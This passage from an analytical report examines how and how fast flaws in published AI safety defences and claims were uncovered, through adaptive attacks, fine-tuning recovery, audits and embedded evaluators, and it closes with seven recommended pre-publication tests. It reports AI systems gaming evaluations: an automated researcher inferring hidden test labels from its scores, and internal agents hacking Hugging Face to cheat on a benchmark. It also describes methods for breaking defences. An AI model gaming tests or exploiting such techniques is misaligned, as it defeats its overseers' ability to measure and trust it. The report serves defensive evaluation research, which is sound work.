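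| Held-out tests and fine-tuning recovery | 4 and 6 months; median 5 months | 3 entries, 4 to 6 months; median 4 to 5 months |
| Downstream-task test | nearly 16 months | 2 entries, 4 and 16 months; median 10 months |
| Outside audit | 0 | no others |

The discoveries by GPT-4o users and by the team that read its own agents' logs fit none of the four routes. The delay was two days for the users and zero for the team.

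Adaptive attacks and fine-tuning tests took about equally long to reveal gaps, though there are too few cases to be sure. The downstream route appears slow because of a single case with a long delay. The audit route appears instant because Apollo tested the models before OpenAI announced the result, so its findings came out with the claim. An audit that began after publication would have a delay like any other test.

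Ulurmak and Kurban did not calculate a combined effect across their 373 studies because the benchmarks, threat models and judges differed too much. Ranking these routes by speed has the same problem. The route varies with the kind of claim, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects on discovery time.

### Explanations for the differences

**Public weights and code.** Access determined who could run a test, but it does not predict very well how quickly a gap was found. Apollo could count the models' remarks about being tested only because OpenAI let it read their reasoning. GPT-4o's gap surfaced within a weekend even though its weights were secret. The weights or code of circuit breakers, TAR and RMU were all public, and their claims lasted between six weeks and six months. The comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods took well over a year, even though anyone with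 a graphics processor could train one.

Published code is also often hard to run. Abad and colleagues found that about 80 percent of the backdoor papers came with source code. When Carlini and colleagues tried to run the public code from 211 image-defence papers for their benchmark, they could reproduce 46. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. They stress that this does not make the papers wrong, but it does slow outsiders down.

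Delays in these cases were not longer where a refutation needed a new technique, and the pattern was closer to the reverse. Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques for the ICLR 2018 defences, and published them about three months after the claims appeared. Two other cases relied mainly on existing methods. Logistic regression, which beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, is far older than language models. Qi and colleagues refuted TAR mainly by running its designers' own attacks several times with different random seeds.

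In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that an "unfortunately large number" of defences had fallen to existing, unmodified attacks. A method was nearly always available, so availability cannot explain why some delays were longer than others. Most of the delay was therefore time before anyone tried.

A rare measurement of the effort involved supports this. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of an attack on an image defence. The attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code to the final break, which the paper calls "not an atypical amount of time". The attacks on the thirteen defences of 2020 each took about as long, which comes to about 33 hours in total. Carlini (2020) writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the whole project took two months, so most of that time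 must have gone into other work, such as choosing and reading papers and writing up the results. By comparison, TAR's four months are nearly 3,000 hours of calendar time.

These times are for experts, however. In March 2025, the agent that broke 75 percent of the defences written as training exercises broke only 13 percent of the real ones, and the best result on real defences was 21 percent. Newer agents may do better, but applying known techniques still took considerable skill at that point.

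The precision of the original claim better explains how quickly a gap was found. The TAR paper specified the attacks, the number of steps and the expected score, so Qi and colleagues knew what to repeat. The circuit-breaker paper reported an implausibly low success rate for one attack, so Schwinn and Geisler knew where to look. The founding claim about sparse autoencoders did not name a task on which they should outperform other methods, and contrary evidence took 16 months to appear. Anthropic named such a task in October 2024, and contrary evidence appeared four months later. Both claims concern the same method, so differences between fields cannot explain the shorter delay, though other researchers were already running such tests by then.

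Even an easily refuted claim can go unnoticed until someone checks it. The paper behind the repeated repairs claimed over 60 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey square, and because there are ten digits, no classifier can be right on more than about 10 percent of those squares. The claim could have been refuted without running an experiment, but the reviewers of a leading security conference accepted it.

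**A property that users notice.** GPT-4o is the only clear example, and its gap was found faster than any other that the developer had not reported itself. Users can't easily notice most of the other properties. For example, they can't tell from chatting with a model whether its weights still hold facts that it refuses to give. Even with GPT-4o, users quickly found only the part of the problem that was obviously absurd in screenshots.

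Discovery time seems to depend on precision when researchers have to find the gap, and on visibility when the public can find it. Neither factor explains the spread in discovery times among the twelve defences tested in 2025, most of which had precise reported scores against named attacks.

### Who the refuters were

Outside researchers found five of the eight gaps. Users, an evaluator working with the developer, and a method's own team each found one. No company found any of them by examining a competitor's product, although OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

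The categories overlap. Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as a response to an attack they had published the previous July. Some of the developers of RMU, StruQ and Prompt Sandwiching helped to break them, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported evidence against a tool it had helped to develop. The group that broke the twelve defences included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the twelve was a Google product.

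The record of who found gaps fits differences in what each group could see better than differences in motive. If motive decided who finds gaps, proponents should have found almost none. Users saw ChatGPT's answers, Apollo saw hidden reasoning, Wen and colleagues saw their agents' logs, and outside researchers saw published methods.

Motive probably matters more for what reaches the public. In both cases with a delay of zero, the disclosed weakness qualified the headline result but did not overturn it. A team that finds a fatal flaw before publication will normally not publish the claim, so the gap never enters a sample like this one. Carlini makes a related point about image defences. Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to attack it seriously, because success would leave them with a negative result they could not publish. He does not accuse designers of cheating.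 Their time is limited, and nobody requires them to attempt a strong attack.

Some broken defences got through peer review by luck. Carlini estimated that each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers, far more than the few qualified people could check.

Outsiders have weak incentives too. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics typically do not count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers publish in batches of eight, nine, ten or thirteen. If a group breaks one defence a month and publishes after the tenth, the first break stays private for nine months and the average one for four and a half, even if each took an afternoon. For example, two researchers who wrote a short note about circuit breakers alone published after 46 days, while the study that included that defence among twelve came out after 16 months.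 The two attacks needed different access, so batching does not explain the whole difference.

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards research on attacks too much. Of 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security, Zhang classified 644 as attack papers and 518 as defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.1 to 1.

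This is compatible with defences being refuted slowly. Zhang counts any paper presenting a new way to harm an AI system as an attack paper, whether or not the system was defended. A new attack on a popular model is much easier to publish than a demonstration that an old attack also defeats last year's defence. In his sample, the three machine-learning conferences that had accepted the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested all published more defences than attacks.

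A handful of people do much of the work of testing published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* cites five works for its count of over thirty broken defences, and Carlini is an author of four. By his own count in 2024, he had broken more than thirty published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. Tramèr helped test the thirteen image defences, RMU, the twelve language-model defences and the five privacy defences. Carlini thought that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could break a weak image defence, and was surprised that dozens were not racing to do it. The workload and interests of the few who do this work probably explain some of the delays that the properties of the defences don't.

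### What each route can miss

An adaptive attack can produce a false alarm if the program that grades the answers is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares language models used as judges with human labels on 6,442 examples, and finds that under attack the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Suppose an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the judge flags 80 percent of harmful answers but also 20 percent of harmless ones. The measured success rate would be 23 percent, and most of the counted successes would be errors. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain their results, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences between defences.

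The other error is to stop too early. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a defence that survived. Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model, cut the average success rate of prompt injection from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack disguised as part of the policy succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time.

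That is encouraging, but an attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the fixed attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse was probably weak. The evaluation covered only one weak open model and included no attacks that relied solely on tools the agent already had permission to use. The paper lists these limits and calls the contrast with other defences suggestive, not conclusive.

Fine-tuning can recover a capability by teaching the knowledge afresh, and whether that makes the test misleading depends on the claim being tested. RMU was supposed to have removed the knowledge, so relearning it from scratch would not have refuted the claim. TAR was supposed to stop attackers from training the ability back in, so recovery counts against it whether the model remembers or relearns. The automated researchers showed a different weakness in held-out tests, where new questions did not expose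 shortcuts that relied on patterns in the answers.

The result of a downstream-task test depends on how well the tester tunes the competing methods. A method that performs worse than the others, as sparse autoencoders did, may still describe the model correctly.

Outside audits depend on an invitation and its terms. Apollo had a few days with GPT-6 Astra and could not draw any conclusion about the model's alignment, so an audit can happen without delay and still leave the gap unmeasured.

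## Which tests could have been run before publication

In most of the eight cases, the people who made the claim could have run the test that later contradicted it. Running it required a method that existed on the claim date, the money or time to use it, and access to the system.

| Route | Method on the claim date | Reported cost | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | mostly available; partly new for the ICLR 2018 defences | two and a half hours of expert time for one image defence; up to 800 queries per scenario for automated text search; $20,000 in prizes for a human contest | the designers |
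| Held-out test and fine-tuning recovery | available | ten texts to undo RMU; about $200 for 10,000 steps on a small model | the designers |
| Downstream-task test | available | 12 hours on one graphics processor for each partly random autoencoder; the labour of collecting 113 datasets | the designers |
| Outside audit | available by invitation | three days for Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra | people the developer admits |
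| Ordinary use | none before release | a public launch | the developer, after launch |

Designers could have run most of the adaptive attacks before publication. Schwinn and Geisler broke circuit breakers with three untuned changes to the designers' own attack. Nasr and colleagues adapted and scaled up existing ideas to attack the twelve language-model defences. Researchers had been using one language model to search for jailbreaks of another since 2023, before any of the twelve appeared. The programs Nasr and colleagues used drew on work from 2024 and 2025, so for StruQ, one of the oldest of the twelve, the designers could only have run a cruder version.

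The ICLR 2018 defences are the main exception, because Athalye and colleagues had to develop some of their techniques. Even so, one useful check on thermometer encoding required only comparing two attack results that its designers already had.

A human contest is harder for a small team to arrange. The prizes in the 2025 contest came to $500 per challenge, but the organisers also had to find more than 500 participants and check their entries. Designers can still try to break their own defence by hand, which takes only their time.

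Fine-tuning tests were the easiest to run. RMU's designers had fine-tuned an unlearned model and reported that the lost accuracy came back. Seven months after the RMU claim, Deeb and Roger published a test that retrains a model on some facts and scores it on others. But the test needs little more than a random split of the questions, and RMU's designers had already made such a split for their probes. For TAR, Qi and colleagues ran three 1,000-step attacks five times each. Those 15,000 steps would cost very roughly $300, based on a forum author's estimate of $200 per 10,000 steps for a different model.

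Downstream tests needed no new method. Most of the work was collecting tasks with known answers. The 2023 autoencoder papers studied small models, for which practical tasks are harder to find. By May 2024 Anthropic had autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and could probably have compared them with simple classifiers.

Some evidence could not have been collected before launch. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery, as Anthropic had been able to do with its own models since 2022, but no laboratory test would have shown how months of agreement affect a vulnerable user. Developers also have to watch or replay real use to see how a model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

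### Why designers skipped these tests or ran them weakly

When a designer's own attack has a low success rate, the rate alone doesn't show whether the defence works or the attack contains a mistake. Carlini and colleagues observed in their 2019 guidelines that attacks very often fail only because people apply them incorrectly, in ways that can be corrected. They quoted Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool" and told designers to switch, once a defence is finished, to trying to prove it ineffective.

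Mistakes in successful attacks are more likely to be found than mistakes in failed ones, because the defence's designers have a strong reason to look for them. One designer of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found the bug that had let the first attack on it exceed the defence's stated limit. Nobody has a comparable reason to search for a bug in an attack that a designer ran and reported as a failure.

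Reviewers accept fixed benchmarks, though the evidence for this is indirect because it comes from the papers they approved. A standard package of attacks looks rigorous and is easy for reviewers to request. Zhang and colleagues tested the defense in "Ensemble everything everywhere" and found that the standard package succeeded on 52 percent of CIFAR-100 pictures, while their adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85 percent. Nasr and colleagues list eight works on language models that reused fixed sets of known attacks, but some of these are company reports, which did not need conference reviewers' approval.

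The incentives to publish also discourage strong tests. Zhang, who counted attack and defence papers in AI security, points out that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, while readers take a defence paper's claim as universal. Researchers who test their own defence thoroughly therefore risk finding a failure that makes it unpublishable. In Zhang's sample, the number of attack papers per defence paper varies by field, from 17 at the vision conference ECCV to 3.5 at USENIX Security and 0.82 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

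Zhang concludes that the field should reward defence research more. That alone could make the problem worse, because more defence papers tested to the same standard would mean more unchecked claims. Rewarding thorough testing, including tests that a defence fails, would help more. Zhang notes that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, so attack papers need scrutiny too.

### Can required tests work at all?

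A sceptic could object that no finite set of tests proves a defence sound, and that developers will train their defences to pass any required test.

Both points have support. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that useless defences could satisfy every item, and note that adversarial training, the most durable defence for image classifiers, does not satisfy them all. They also warn that following the list mechanically will probably do harm. Developers have also trained against the test. TAR's designers trained it on a short form of one attack that had broken it, and Anthropic chose training data for Claude Sonnet 5 by its Petri audit scores.

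The tests have a more modest purpose than proof, which is to remove false claims before anyone relies on them. Most of the refuted claims in these cases would have failed a test that required few resources. A finite test can also support a claim with stated limits. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest that current techniques can provide "bounded rather than absolute robustness", and that results depend on the attacker's budget. For example, a designer could write that an attacker who knew the design failed in 800 queries per scenario. Readers can check that claim, and it does not cover attacks that use more queries.

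Training against the test is a more serious problem, and Nasr and colleagues say explicitly that designers should not treat their automated attacks as a target. A rule that a defence must withstand one named program encourages designers to train against that program. A rule that someone must devise a new attack after the designers have frozen the defence is much harder to exploit, because the attack does not exist during training. Designers could also be required to show that their attack finds a weakness planted on purpose. Training the defence can't improve that result, because the check is on the attack. Outsiders still can't easily tell how hard a tester tried.

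### Guidelines, released code and prizes

Nine researchers wrote the 2019 guidelines, among them Nicolas Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and Aleksander Mądry, who had helped to develop adversarial training. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several defences that had already failed. Many of the tests take little work. For example, the researchers recommended confirming that accuracy falls to the level of guessing as the attacker is allowed larger changes to the input, and that attacks using gradients beat attacks without them.

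Evaluators should also report, for each picture, whether any of their attacks succeeded. If one attack fools the model on the first 50 of 100 pictures and another fools it on the other 50, each has a success rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both fools the model on all 100.

Under the guidelines, designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, for example, became easier to beat once attackers knew about its hidden summarising task. A defence may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it by asking questions.

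The evidence on whether later papers followed the guidelines is mixed. Adaptive attacks became standard in image-defence papers, but the increase had begun before 2019, and many of the attacks were weak. In 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere" relied on a standard attack package to evaluate its defence. Zhang and colleagues found that two existing diagnostics would have given strong evidence against that evaluation. One was the test with planted adversarial examples. The other was a plot of the network's error around a picture, which showed spikes that would trap any attack that follows gradients.

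Language-model research started from a lower standard but shows signs of improving. The designers of Progent, the rule-enforcing defence for agents, had run adaptive attacks on it before an outside group did, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A separate benchmark then found other problems, including rules that blocked legitimate work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, breaks an earlier jailbreak defence, and reports an adaptive test of the replacement it proposes. These few papers do not show how common adaptive testing is.

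Releasing code and weights helps outsiders test a defence. Carlini and colleagues ask for the exact trained model behind the published numbers, with a one-line script that runs the whole defence. Zhang and colleagues had only the public code for "Ensemble everything everywhere", so they could test only a weaker version of it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers also give people an easy way to type attacks at a defence. These steps shorten the time to a refutation after publication. To get the same benefit before publication, designers would have to give the system to another group first.

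The main evidence for prizes is the 2025 contest that Nasr and colleagues ran to test defences others had already published. The contestants did better than the automated search, but the contest does not show how much of their success was due to the money and how much to how many of them there were, or whether a prize would attract anyone to an obscure defence.

Automated attackers are cheaper than human ones, and designers can run them as often as they like. Their failures are less informative than their successes. The 2025 search missed weaknesses that people found, and early AI agents working alone broke few real image defences. Later attackers are more persistent, and one from 2026 broke a chatbot defence only after hundreds of rounds.

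### Test sets that researchers cannot see

Keeping a final test set secret stops designers from tuning a method to its questions, but it does not help if the test provides the wrong kind of evidence. RMU passed its designers' private test because it suppressed the model's answers to private and public questions alike without removing the underlying knowledge.

A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with use. One of Anthropic's automated researchers worked out hidden labels from its scores, and in the August 2026 study people weakened a hidden set by choosing methods with it. A hidden set works best if it differs in kind from the development data and researchers use it only once, after they have chosen their methods.

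### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The promises came after OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. This fits the eight cases, in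 which precise claims were easier to test.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, started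 on that tier.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows what such access can add. It came out on 5 November after an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a companion review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders reading only the public version of the risk report would have had much less basis for that judgement.

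Redactions limit how far others can check METR's assessment. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could help other developers speed up. According to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the project began well before the September commitment and is separate from it. It is therefore evidence about the value of access, not about whether Anthropic has kept that commitment.

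On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's project is the most relevant to gaps between metrics and properties. For six weeks, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that covers both training and internal use of the models, and will check whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about subversion. METR will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

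Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on an approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides and quotes Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for two outside investigators, whom the company had recently fired. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

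The evaluators' independence is also in doubt because the companies choose them and sometimes pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Some outside funding is available, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

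These programmes cover two companies. Most of the refuted claims in the eight cases came from research papers, and for those the designers are still the only people certain to have access before publication.

### Seven tests to run first

The following tests need no outside help and run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Remove the attacker's limits and confirm that the attack then succeeds. The low success rate of an unrestricted attack on circuit breakers would have pointed to a faulty attack. Defensive distillation would probably have failed the same check.
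2. Compare the method with a simple alternative and with a partly random version of itself. Sparse autoencoders would have faced logistic regression and random features before their scores became standard.
3. Measure the property with a score that training did not reward. Asking GPT-4o the same questions while claiming opposite opinions would have put a number beside the testers' unease.
4. Repeat every attack with at least five random seeds and report the worst result. TAR's claim to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps would not have survived.
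5. Retrain the model on some of the supposedly removed facts and test it on the rest. RMU's designers would have seen that the knowledge was still there.
6. Score the finished method once, on a new kind of data that played no part in choosing it. The headline for Anthropic's automated researchers would then have rested on something other than a test set they could query freely.
7. Freeze the defence, then attack all of it with full knowledge of its design, both by hand and with an automated search. Meta SecAlign's near-zero attack success rate would not have survived such a search.
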